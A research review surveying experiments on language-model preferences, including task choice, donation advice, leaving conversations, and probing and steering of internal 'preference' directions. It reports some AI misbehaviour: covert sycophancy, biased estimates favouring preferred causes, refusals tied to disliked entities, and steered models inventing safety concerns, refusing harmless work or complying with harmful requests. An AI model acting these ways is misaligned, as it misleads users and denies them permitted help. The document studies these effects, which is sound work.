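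The "leisure" result shows only that assistants choose questions that lead to the kind of text they write when given no topic. A network with a strong tendency to produce one kind of text could do this without any internal state that rates the topic as better. The wording of the leisure questions may also have made assistants more likely to choose them, because a language model wrote the questions and the assistants generally preferred well-written ones.

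Wang and colleagues also found that assistants avoid questions where the honest answer would be unwelcome, which they call covert sycophancy. Older assistants flattered their users instead. With other features held constant, such questions scored 310 points lower on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. At that gap, an assistant would pick the question over an otherwise similar one about 14% of the time. The evidence is correlational, and it depends on the models' own labels for the questions, on which they agreed only moderately.

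These preferences determine which work gets done, but we can't infer from them how well an assistant does a disliked task when it has no choice.

### Advice, refusals and test scores

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of behaviour in each of five unnamed post-trained models from two developers. They first had each model choose between every pair of 72 entities that could receive donations, and ranked the entities by these choices. They then measured the models' behaviour in separate conversations, so an earlier answer could not influence a later one.

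When a simulated user asked which of two entities to donate to, the model's advice closely matched its own preferences, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98 (1 means an identical order). When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 entities, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91. This evidence that preferences affect behaviour is weaker than it appears, because asking which entity a model prefers is nearly the same as asking which one a user should support. The request also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which might have encouraged the model to use its own ranking.

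Models also refused to give advice more often when they ranked the entities low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83, although nobody had asked them to express a preference by refusing. Three of the models also cited neutrality in 27–30% of refusals involving the least-preferred quarter of entities, but in only 1–2% of those involving the most-preferred quarter. Controversy might explain part of this pattern, since a controversial organisation could both rank low and trigger a trained habit of staying out of disputes.

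The researchers told the models that correct answers to reading questions would help a user win money for one of the entities. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, two showed no relationship, and one tended to be less accurate for entities it preferred. In one of the first two models, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least-preferred entity to 89.5% for the most-preferred, about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. On harder tasks that required web searches or breaking into practice computer systems, preferences made no detectable difference, but the experiment was too small to detect a slight one.

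Slama and colleagues offer two explanations. Training for helpfulness may suppress preferences whenever a task is framed as helping a user, in which case they could reappear in models with less of this training. Alternatively, the preferences may be shallow associations, strong enough to affect how a model ranks a list but too weak to affect a long piece of work. Comparing models with different amounts of helpfulness training could help decide between them.

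### Leaving a conversation

Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, let models end a conversation by calling a software tool, writing a special phrase, or answering a direct question about whether they wanted to leave. The researchers had three post-trained open models continue real conversations between users and ChatGPT models.

The models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method. These rates are probably too high, because models left up to four times as often when another model had written the earlier replies, and the direct question produced many false alarms. After correcting for both problems, the researchers estimate true rates of 0.06% to 7%.

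Some departures followed abuse or harmful requests, but others are harder to explain with safety training. Models left after a user corrected a mistake, insisted on being the assistant, or asked for a scene about a six-month-old tuna sandwich. Leaving also differs from refusing. In up to 13% of the real conversations, a model left at a point where it would not otherwise have refused. Prompts designed to get around safety training made two Qwen models refuse less but leave more.

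Choosing to leave has a real effect on the conversation, and developers did not directly train these models to do it. However, the method strongly affected which conversations a model left. The experiment also didn't compare the departures with a separate ranking or vary what a model would lose by leaving. The models may therefore have followed a fixed rule, such as leaving whenever a topic is disgusting.

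### Biased estimates and persistence

Some experiments have made a good outcome depend on a model's work and found large effects. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked post-trained models for their most accurate estimate of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above some threshold and to a bad cause if it was below. Other prompts swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's own median estimate when nobody mentioned a bet, so an unaffected model's estimates should favor the good cause half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58%.

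Here the benefit to the good cause depended on which number the model gave, whereas Zhou and Ackerman's rewards depended on how well the model wrote. The estimates may also reflect the user's wishes more than the model's, since the bias was among the strongest when the only stake was whether the user and the friend would have to run 200 metres naked.

In another of these experiments, a user asked the model to pick one of two leisure activities at random for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's picks had a correlation of about 0.8 with how much it said it liked each activity. When the model could call a coin-flipping tool, the correlation fell to nearly zero. A tool that gave the time in seconds removed less of the bias, perhaps because the model could still decide which activity an even number stood for.

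Betley and colleagues also found signs that models' stated preferences are linked to effort. They told models to send a small amount of Bitcoin to a named recipient, using a payment tool that always failed, and counted the attempts. Models tried more often for recipients they said they liked, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. There were fewer than twenty recipients, so the lowest correlation could easily be due to chance, and the researchers call the experiment exploratory. It is still the best evidence so far that a preference can affect how hard a model tries.

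### Choosing between actions and working harder

In most of these results, a measured preference affects behaviour when the model has to choose among alternatives and the preference bears directly on the choice, as when it recommends a charity, picks a task or leaves a conversation. The preference has little or no effect when the task is fixed and the model can promote the outcome only by doing the task better. The Bitcoin experiment fits this pattern because the model chooses between trying again and giving up after each failed payment. The drop in quality for harmful causes fits less well, unless it is a partial refusal.

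Measured preferences are imperfect predictors even of other choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* used language models' answers to direct questions to predict how they would play the last round of strategic games, when there were no later moves to plan for. The predictions differed from actual play most consistently in how much money the model earned for itself.

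Learning to predict text could produce this pattern. People's opinions of charities strongly affect which one they recommend, so a good predictor has to connect the two. An essay about bike lanes contains few clues about what its author would gain by winning a prize, but calling the writer "world-class" makes better prose more likely. This explanation could be tested by telling the model that the essay's author has devoted their life to saving pandas. If the essays then improved when the reward was helping pandas, that would show that the network can simulate a motivated writer even though the same reward does not motivate the Assistant.

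But the experiments on incentives, task choice, donations and leaving conversations all used post-trained models. Post-training rewards assistants for working well whatever the user's purpose, so it could equally have produced the pattern.

The experiments also provide little evidence about whether models act on tradeoffs, because they rarely vary how much a model must give up to get what it prefers. Wang and colleagues varied the length of their tasks, but one version was always twice as long as the other, and the model got nothing in return for the extra work. A stronger test would let the model choose between 20 temperature conversions with no donation and a longer list with a donation to a charity it likes. The experimenter could lengthen the second list until the model chose the first, then check whether the model would accept a longer list for a larger donation.

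## Probes and interventions inside the network

Different computations can produce the same choices, so a choice experiment cannot show how a network arrived at its answer. To find out, researchers record and alter the activations of open models. Almost all the models studied this way have been post-trained.

### What a linear probe reads

For each token of a text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, known as the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Gemma-3-27B has 5,376 numbers per token and 62 layers. A linear probe turns the list at one layer and one token into an estimate of utility:

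û = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here the x's are the activations, the w's are the probe's weights and b is a constant. To train a probe, a researcher fits utilities to the model's choices, records the activations that each option produces, and finds the weights that bring the probe's estimates closest to the utilities. Training the probe does not change the network. The researcher then tests the probe on options that were not used to train it.

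The weights also define the direction in activation space along which the estimate rises fastest. To steer a model, an experimenter adds a multiple of this direction to the activations while it runs.

A probe can estimate utilities accurately without detecting a preference. Suppose half of the tasks are maths problems with an average utility of 1, the other half average −1, and utilities within each half have a standard deviation of 0.5. A probe that detected only whether a task was a maths problem would have a correlation of about 0.89 with the utilities, but it could not distinguish the maths problems the model preferred from the rest.

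The three tests of an evaluative representation help rule out such a detector. The direction should predict choices on topics absent from the probe's training, follow changes in the model's preference for the same task, and change the model's choice when an experimenter steers along it. A maths detector fails the first two tests but could pass the third, because a model that prefers maths might choose any task whose activations were steered to look more like those of a maths problem. Steering is therefore convincing only in combination with the other tests.

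Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility from the activations produced by that outcome alone. In larger models, these estimates predicted held-out choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices. The researchers concluded that value systems exist inside the networks as well as in their answers. But larger models also represent the content of an outcome in more detail, which would improve the estimates too. The study did not steer the models or change their preferences to rule this out.

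### Predicting choices on new topics

Gilg and colleagues applied all three tests to two post-trained models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They collected 6,000 tasks from five sources, including real conversations with ChatGPT, competition maths and harmful requests. The models chose which of two tasks to complete, and the researchers fitted utilities to the choices. Gemma's highest-utility tasks included writing a comic story set in the television series *Outlander*, and its lowest-utility tasks included giving advice on bribing disgruntled employees.

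The researchers used 4,000 tasks to fit each probe, 1,000 to choose a setting that keeps the weights small, and 1,000 to test it. They read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. To test the probes on new topics, they sorted the tasks into 14 topics, trained a probe on 13 and applied it to the one left out.

| Model | Correlation with utilities of new tasks | Correlation when the topic is also new |
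|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

A probe that only detected maths would not produce the second column, but one that captured a richer description of the task might, since a new topic can share features such as length or harmfulness with the old ones. To test this, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate network that turns a passage into a list of numbers summarising its content. The probes on Gemma and Qwen predicted the utilities better than this baseline did, and by a larger margin on new topics. The comparison is imperfect because the encoder's probe also learned from the models' utilities and may have picked up some evaluative information.

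### Changing the preference while keeping the task

For the second test, Gilg and colleagues paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless request on the same topic. They wrote a reply that fulfilled each request, gave it to the model as if the model had written it, and read the probe at the end. They did this with the default Assistant and again with a prompt describing a cruel character named Damien Kross. The table shows the average probe score for the harmful replies minus the average for the harmless ones.

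| Probe | Assistant | Evil character |
|---|---|---|
| On Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| On the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The Gemma probe was trained only on the Assistant's choices, yet it gave harmful replies the higher scores when the model played a character who prefers them. The encoder probe's scores did not reverse, but the gap between them shrank by about two-thirds, so the wording of the evil prompt probably accounts for part of the change in Gemma too. The reversal occurred only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the probe at the reply. In Qwen, and in Gemma when they read it at the end of the user's request, the gap shrank without reversing.

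Smaller changes to the prompt gave more consistent results. In one experiment, the prompt contained a ten-sentence biography in which only one sentence changed. That sentence might describe TED talks on AI as fascinating or as painfully dull. When the researchers compared the two versions, the probe ranked the task about that interest first among 50 in 36 of 40 cases for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

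The biography states the preference in words, so the probe may only be detecting that the text describes someone who likes TED talks. A further experiment makes this less likely. It put prompts such as "You love cheese; you find math tedious" before tasks such as a maths problem about cheese. The prompt doesn't specify how much the love of cheese should count against the boredom of maths, so the weighting has to come from the model. Across 48 such conditions, changes in the probe's score had a correlation of 0.88 with changes in the model's choices. This is the closest the study comes to observing a tradeoff inside a network. The experiment did not vary how much cheese or maths a task contained, so it could not test for a switch point.

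### Steering the choice

In the steering experiment, Gemma was again given two tasks and chose one. Gilg and colleagues added a vector in the probe's direction to the activations for the words of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. When the vector's length was 6% of the activations' average length, Gemma chose the task with the added vector about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose that same task about 1% of the time. A vector of the same length in a random direction had no effect. The researchers settled on the 6% limit after seeing the results, but that choice can't explain such a large effect.

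Pushing only one task produced about half the swing. When both tasks were harmless, a negative push could make Gemma reject a task every time, but a positive push made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that ordinary requests are already near the top of the Assistant's preference scale.

Steering worked best at layer 23 and had little effect outside layers 17 to 26, whereas the probe read utilities most accurately around layer 32. Another experiment suggests why the layers differ. The researchers ran the same two tasks in both orders and copied the activations at the end of one prompt into the other. If they carried a choice, Gemma should switch to it. Copying a single layer had almost no effect up to layer 24, changed more than half of the choices between layers 28 and 34, and stopped working at layer 35. Gemma thus seems to evaluate the tasks while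 processing their words, then gather the result at the end of the prompt a few layers later.

Some of the information the model gathers there is only a task's position in the prompt. When the researchers replaced both tasks in the receiving prompt with unrelated ones, the copied activations still changed about 31% of the choices, compared with about 84% when the tasks were the same. The rest of the effect depended on the tasks themselves, and relabeling them from A and B to 1 and 2 made little difference.

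The direction also affected behaviour when Gemma wasn't choosing between tasks. With a negative push, Gemma refused harmless requests and invented safety concerns. With a positive push, it complied with 65% of harmful requests that it otherwise always refused, and sometimes turned down ordinary work as beneath it. This is evidence that a state connected with task choices can affect other behaviour. But the experimenters imposed the state throughout the text, so we don't know whether it has these effects at the strength it normally reaches.

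### Do different characters share the direction?

If a network simulates many characters, it could keep a separate record of each one's preferences or reuse one record for whichever character is speaking. Gilg and colleagues compared seven characters in Gemma: the Assistant, the evil character, a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences.

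A probe trained on the Assistant might predict another character's choices merely because the two have similar tastes, so its correlation with that character's utilities should be compared with the correlation between the two characters' own utilities. The Assistant's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the evil character's. The Assistant's probe, applied to the activations Gemma produced as the evil character, predicted that character's utilities weakly, with a correlation of +0.243. For all 42 ordered pairs of characters, the probe's correlation was higher than the correlation between the characters' utilities.

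The Assistant's probe transferred to other characters better for steering than for prediction. Pushing the two tasks in opposite directions along the probe raised the rate at which the other six characters chose the favoured task from about 5% to about 95%. Steering could make even the evil character choose a harmless task over a harmful one, which counts against the idea that the direction simply makes Gemma follow its character prompt more closely.

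We might expect this from a simulator, which has to represent what the current speaker wants, so it doesn't show that the network has wants of its own. On the shoggoth view, probes trained on different characters might all give predictions skewed towards the ranking of the creature behind those characters. Gilg and colleagues found that each probe's predictions were instead skewed towards the ranking of the character it was trained on. After they controlled for the preferences of the character being tested, a probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with its training character's utilities and 0.29 with the Assistant's. They looked only for rankings that resembled those of one of the seven characters, so they could have missed a hidden ranking unlike any of these.

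In an earlier abstract, Gilg and colleagues described the preference representation as "largely shared across personas". In the latest version, they claim only that some preference information transfers. One experiment counts against the stronger claim. They fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist, which put the character in the model's weights as well as its prompt. A probe trained on this sadist correlated at 0.71 with the sadist's utilities. But the default Assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe correlated at 0.05 with the Assistant's.

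Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the default assistant did better than the comparison for all eleven fine-tuned characters tested. The larger Qwen model may represent its characters' preferences more separately, or training a model to play a sadist may change the network more than training it to play a sarcastic or poetic assistant.

### Why reading and steering can come apart

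The probe predicted utilities better in Qwen than in Gemma, but steering along its direction barely changed Qwen's choices. The largest swing in any of the six layers tested was 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Steering up to forty times more strongly raised the swing to at most 17 points, with no steady trend. This was a pilot with only ten pairs of tasks. Qwen is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and steering with a single direction tends to work less well on such models.

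More generally, a good probe may not steer well. Suppose one number in the activations rises when a model favours a task, and a second number is unrelated to that preference, but long prompts raise both. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the effect of length. Steering along the probe's direction then raises the first number but also lowers the second.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this difference in three smaller post-trained models. They compared probes with a simpler direction, the average activation for one class of texts minus the average for the other. They set the steering strength so that each direction disturbed unrelated text equally. The best probe for truthfulness then changed the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as the simpler direction did. For sentiment, the best probe steered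 about as well as the simpler direction, so the size of the problem depends on the concept. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe could detect whether a model would answer correctly, but none of seven ways of choosing a direction made it answer correctly more often. Qwen may therefore have an evaluative state that a different direction would control, but nobody has yet shown this.

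Even in Gemma, choices do not depend on the direction alone. Gilg and colleagues removed it from the activations at every token, and the model still made the same choice in 98% to 99% of pairs, even at layer 23, where steering works best. Removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving between 75% and about 96% the same. The most likely explanation is that many directions carry the information, so the model does not need any one of them. Removing one direction out of 5,376 may also be too small a change to matter.

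A related experiment found other directions that predict preferences. The researchers removed the original direction from the recorded activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe predicted preferences for new tasks on familiar topics almost as well as the first probe but, unlike the first, failed on new topics. The experiment shows that Gemma's choices don't require the original direction, although steering shows that they can depend on it.

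### Good tasks and true statements

The same probes that predict task choices also separate true statements from false ones. Gilg and colleagues tested them on 500 true and 500 false commonsense claims that both Gemma and Qwen could judge correctly. True claims scored 1.9 standard deviations higher than false ones in Gemma and about 1.27 higher in Qwen. If the scores follow bell curves, a random true claim outscores a random false one about 91% of the time in Gemma and 82% in Qwen.

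The probe may still be measuring a preference, since an honest Assistant may prefer to state the truth. A prompt that described Gemma as a compulsive liar reversed the gap, from +1.9 to −1.84. This rules out a fixed detector of truth and is consistent with a state that tracks what the current character would prefer to say. But telling the model to lie also reversed the text encoder's scores, so this evidence is weaker than the corresponding result for harmful tasks.

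The direction could instead represent something broader than preference, such as agreement or approval. Lu, Song and Wang (2025) argue in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* that such a direction exists. They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to support or oppose statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and found the direction along which its activations varied most. This direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation at layer 28, and a statement's position along it correlated at 0.89 with the model's answer.

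Lu and colleagues then looked for the same direction in other judgements. When the model classified words such as "gain" and "loss" as positive or negative, the positions of its activations along this direction had a correlation of 0.96 with their positions along a direction derived from the words themselves. For simple claims about the alphabet, such as "a" coming before "b", the correlation with a separately derived truth direction was 0.995. The researchers call the original direction the valence-assent axis because it seems to combine "this is good" with "this is true".

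Steering along the axis changed the model's verdicts and the reasons it gave for them. When the researchers steered it towards "no" on a question about toads and frogs, its explanation focused on the differences between the two, and when they steered it towards "yes", the explanation was that toads belong to the same biological group as frogs. Some explanations supported the verdict with errors, such as placing "i" before "h" in the alphabet to justify putting "ice" before "house". All eight instruction-tuned models in the study showed similar effects.

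The very high correlation for truth may overstate how much the two concepts overlap. In the alphabet task, the model had to answer "right" or "wrong", which are positive and negative words, so a direction for giving a positive verdict would fit both tasks. In the smaller models, the axis also matched the model's own answers better than the correct ones. The axis therefore seems to represent the model's verdict more than truth or goodness.

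Gilg and colleagues' probe probably detects this kind of verdict to some extent, since a model that favours a task will usually agree to do it. Two findings suggest that agreement isn't the whole explanation. If the probe mainly detected which requests the Assistant would refuse, its direction should depend heavily on the harmful tasks in its training data. But when the researchers left out the main source of those tasks, the new direction had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the old one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A strong positive push along the probe's direction also sometimes made Gemma reject work as beneath it, which is hard to describe as more agreement. The probe appears to detect an evaluation, but perhaps one that covers statements and replies as well as tasks.

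Lu and colleagues also found that steering did not affect choices between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana". The axis could still play a role in ordinary preferences, because they applied the same steering to the whole prompt, which favors neither word. Gilg and colleagues instead raised one option along the axis and lowered the other.

### Emotions and the value of a place

Other researchers have looked for representations of emotion rather than choice. According to Gilg and colleagues, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by comparing activations from stories about different emotions, and showed that these directions affect what the model writes. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), steering along one direction made replies more positive or negative, while steering along another changed their emotional intensity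 with little effect on how positive they were. A change of tone is weak evidence about preference, because a novelist can write a gloomy scene without disliking the work. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering towards anger also made the text barely coherent.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested how steering affects a model's choices separately from how it affects the tone of its text. Seven post-trained models each wrote short passages about two imaginary places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7". The researchers then ran the same text through the model again and steered it during the passages about one zone, by adding a direction derived from passages about pleasant and unpleasant states to its activations. They then turned the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue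 in. The text was identical in every condition, so only the model's stored activations could make its choice differ between conditions.

In five of the seven models, the choice shifted towards zones steered positively and away from zones steered negatively, and stronger steering had larger effects. Steering along random directions had much less effect. Gemma-3-27B was one of the two exceptions, although Gilg and colleagues could control its task choices almost completely. A direction for pleasant feelings may therefore differ from one learned from task choices, though the two experiments also steered at different times.

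In all three models tested, steering moved the choice by about the same amount when the passages described visits by someone named Maya instead of the model's own visits. In another test, it also moved the models' predictions about Sam, who had visited neither zone. The network seems to have stored something like "this is a good place" instead of a record that it had enjoyed itself there. This state is evaluative, but the evaluation is not necessarily the model's any more than Maya's. This state had little influence on choices in the base version of OLMo-2-32B, the model Berg and Kaiser studied most closely.

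The researchers also gave the assistant version of OLMo a tool that removed an unexplained "adjustment" to its processing. OLMo used the tool on about 35% of turns when the adjustment was strongly negative, 7% when it was in a random direction, and 4% to 5% when it was positive. When OLMo could apply a positive adjustment to itself, it did so about as often as when the researchers had imposed no adjustment. Removing a negative state is an action rather than a stated preference, and OLMo did it more often when the state was stronger. But OLMo could see what it had written under the adjustment, so it may have used the tool to correct gloomy text.

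### Tracing pain and pleasure to a choice

In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) examined the first 16 of the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B-it, a post-trained model, as it played Keeling and colleagues' game. In that game, either picking 3 earns the most points but brings pain, or picking 2 earns one point less but brings pleasure.

Probes distinguished pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly from the first two layers onward. This requires little processing by the network, because each prompt contains either the word "pain" or the word "pleasure". Bianco and Shiller report that a probe based only on word counts scored 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That figure probably understates how well the wording alone distinguishes the prompts, since word counts should separate them completely.

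The intensity of the feeling was most readable in later layers. At the final token, the best probes explained 80% of the variation in numbered pain, at layer 15, and 83% of the variation in numbered pleasure, at layer 10. Both probes used the output of attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. The researchers trained and scored these probes on the same prompts, so the figures may not hold for new ones.

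To test whether this information affects the choice, the researchers subtracted the average activation for pain prompts from the average for pleasure prompts, then shifted the model's activations along the resulting direction. They measured the logit of "2" minus the logit of "3". The last column of the table gives this difference as the probability of choosing 2 when only 2 and 3 are possible.

| Intervention at the final token | Logit gap | Chance of 2 |
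|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 78% |
| Push towards pleasure, residual stream, layer 15 | 2.19 | 90% |
| Push towards pain, residual stream, layer 15 | −0.31 | 42% |
| Push towards pleasure, attention output, layer 14 | 3.25 | 96% |
| Push towards pain, attention output, layer 14 | −0.94 | 28% |
| Remove the direction, residual stream, layer 15 | 1.13 | 75% |

These are the largest effects, and the layer-15 pushes had a strength of 200 units. Pushes of one or two units did almost nothing. The pain–pleasure direction had little control over the gap compared with the direction that directly separates the tokens "2" and "3", where a push of 200 units changed the gap by 50 to 59. At layer 13, the effect of the pain–pleasure direction reversed. Replacing the whole activation at layer 15 with the average for pain or pleasure prompts changed nothing. No single attention head (one of the parallel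 units that make up attention) in layer 14 accounted for the effect.

The direction of the effect is also hard to interpret. The game attaches pain to 3 and pleasure to 2, so both should make 2 more attractive. In a preliminary run, the model chose 2 more often when the game involved pain than when it involved pleasure. Yet pushing its activations towards pain made it more likely to choose 3. An association between the word "pleasure" and the number 2 may explain this effect, rather than a wish to avoid pain.

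The model's choices also depended little on the intensities that the probes could detect. It avoided 3 in nearly all of about 900 pain trials, whether the pain was mild or excruciating. In the pleasure trials, it almost always chose 2 when the prompt gave the intensity as a number and 3 when the prompt described it in words. The network contained graded information about pain but barely used it in this game. Command R+ would be a better model for tracing a tradeoff, because its weights are public and its choices did depend on the level of pain when the prompt gave that level as a number.

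## Comparisons of models before and after post-training

Almost all experiments on language models' preferences have used assistants, whose choices reflect both training to predict text and post-training. Testing the same network before and after post-training could separate the two influences. Few researchers have done this, partly because a base model given a question may continue with another question instead of an answer.

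### Getting a choice from a base model

Liu and colleagues gave the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B survey questions with numbered answers, and took the number with the highest logit as the model's answer. Each model picked the first answer to at least 94.9% of the questions. The researchers decided that these answers could not count as value preferences, so they scored the models only after post-training.

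A strong bias toward answering "1" can hide a weak response to the options' content. Buchanan and Foster's method of swapping the options would reveal it. Suppose the logit of "1" is 3.0 higher than the logit of "2" when saving a forest is option 1, and 2.6 higher when it is option 2. The model's top answer is "1" both times, but without the bias it would choose the forest 55% of the time. Liu and colleagues scored only the top answer, so they could have missed an effect this small.

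Another approach is a few-shot prompt, which puts several answered questions before the real one so that the model continues the pattern. The examples can bias the result, because a base model's predictions depend on what the earlier answers suggest about the writer. Using examples unrelated to values, such as which of two numbers is larger, and making each option correct equally often reduce this risk.

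The October 2026 study *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* tested Pythia, a family of open base models, with unfinished sentences instead of questions. It averaged the probability of each animal over 50 sentences such as "My favorite animal is the". In the versions with 160 million parameters, the selected animals started with average probabilities between 0.11% and 1.24%, and "dog" was always among the top two.

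"Dog" may rank high only because it is a common word, so the researchers also used prompts such as "The capital of France is" to check that later training had not made an animal's name more likely after every prompt. "The animal in the photograph is the" would be a closer control. If "dog" had a probability of 1.2% after the sentence about favourites and 1.0% after the one about the photograph, its high ranking would come mostly from how often people mention dogs.

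Even a corrected probability may only measure what writers tend to like. In one experiment, the researchers trained base models on thousands of documents that mentioned in passing how much people love bears. They had told the model that generated the documents not to include lines like "My favorite animal is...". The trained base models still gave "bear" a higher probability as the speaker's own favorite. A good predictor should do this, since a speaker from a world where people love bears probably loves them too.

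### Love, freedom and reward models

Completions can still show whether base models differ before any assistant training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared the base versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. They used 54 prompts, half like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half about the worst thing ever. For each prompt, they ranked 82 nouns by the probability each model gave them. Experts had sorted the nouns into "communion" words about relationships, such as "love" and "family", and "agency" words about individual goals, such as "success" and "ability".

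Gemma ranked communion words higher than Llama did as answers to the positive prompts, and Llama ranked agency words higher. The negative prompts reversed the pattern. If the difference came only from how often "love" appeared in the training text, the same model would rank it higher for both kinds of prompt. The two models must therefore differ in which words they associate with good and bad things. The assistant versions of the same models differed in the same way.

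The researchers then tested whether this difference persists in reward models, which are language models that developers retrain on preference data and use to score an assistant's replies during post-training. Among ten leading open reward models, those built on Gemma favoured communion words more, and agency words less, than those built on Llama did. But the Llama-based models also scored communion words highly. Their ten highest-scoring words included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

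These ten reward models had different training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions was widest at the start and narrowed until about a third of the way through training. More data reduced the gap further, and the researchers estimate that offsetting it takes at least 100,000 comparisons. After that many, reward models built on Qwen still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma.

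The formula for the ideal result of reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, shows why such a bias could reach an assistant:

P_after(y) = P_before(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for reply y, β sets how strongly the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model is twice as likely to answer "love" as "freedom". If both answers get the same reward, the ratio stays at two to one. If β is 1 and the reward model scores "love" 0.69 higher because of a bias from pretraining, the ratio becomes four to one. A bias from pretraining can therefore affect an assistant through both its starting probabilities and the reward.

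However, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models starting from the assistant versions of Gemma and Llama, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of pretraining. The evidence that the bias began in pretraining comes from the base models' word probabilities.

Word likelihoods are also not preferences between outcomes. A model can name love as the greatest thing without having to give up any freedom for it, and none of the prompts varied the amount of anything. The two base models may differ only because they learned from different texts. If the writers in Gemma's training data name love more often, an ideal predictor of those writers will too.

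### A probe on a base model

A probe reads a model's activations while it processes text, so the model doesn't have to give an answer. Gilg's earlier online report on the Gemma experiments, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* (2026), used probes to compare a base model with its post-trained version. Gilg first fitted utilities to the task choices of the post-trained Gemma-3-27B. Gilg then trained three probes to predict those utilities, one from the post-trained model's activations, one from the base model's activations, and one from the output of a small text encoder. Each probe was trained on eleven topics and tested on a twelfth.

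| What the probe reads | Correlation with the assistant's utilities on a new topic | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Post-trained Gemma | 0.82 | 67% |
| Base Gemma | 0.63 | 40% |
| Text encoder | 0.35 | 12% |

Training on prediction had therefore already given the network much of the information needed to predict the assistant's choices. The assistant's probe outperformed the base model's most on harmful requests, legal and security questions, sensitive creative writing, maths and coding. Developers concentrate on these areas in post-training, so the gap may show where post-training changed the network's evaluations.

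But Gilg took activations from different tokens in the two networks. In the assistant, they came from a marker that opens the model's turn. The base model had not learned to use that marker, so Gilg used the last token of the task instead. Post-training may teach a network to summarize the request at the marker, while the last token of a task could be a full stop or the end of "thanks". Some of the difference between 0.82 and 0.63 may therefore come from the choice of token.

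A more serious problem is that all three probes predicted the assistant's preferences. A probe could do this using a base model that doesn't share those preferences. The base model might represent how harmful, technical or imaginative a task is, and the probe could weight those features to match the assistant's choices. The base model's advantage over the text encoder may mean only that it represents tasks in more detail.

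Gilg suggests two ways to interpret the result. Pretraining may build a representation of what the current character values, and the network may reuse it for every character it simulates, including the Assistant after post-training. Alternatively, the base model may have only complex descriptive features that happen to correlate with value, like an animal's internal record that an action leads to food. Post-training might then turn these features into evaluations that guide choices.

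Researchers could decide between these interpretations by giving the base model stories about characters with opposite tastes. If the first interpretation is right, the probe's score for the same task should change with the character, and steering along the probe's direction should change what the character chooses. Berg and Kaiser's steering had little influence on the choices of the base version of OLMo-2-32B, which favours the second interpretation. But they steered along a direction for pleasant states, which may differ from a direction for task preferences.

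### What each stage of post-training changes

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families through post-training. They asked the models 550 open questions on eleven topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and had GPT-4o classify each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed. For the base models, they added "Response:" after each question to encourage an answer.

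The first stage, supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues, changed these stances quickly. Training Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT models, raised its probability of a neutral reply about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first 9% of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by a model, raised its probability of a supportive reply by 15 points and hardly raised that of a neutral one. The researchers estimated that 72.3% of the relevant WildChat replies were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive, so the models largely adopted the stances in their training data.

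Next, the researchers trained the models on pairs of better and worse replies. They describe the further changes as minimal. Most were small, but one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. The researchers think the changes were usually small because the better and worse replies in standard datasets express similar stances and differ mainly in style. The formula for reinforcement learning implies the same result, since a reward that doesn't depend on stance doesn't change the balance of stances.

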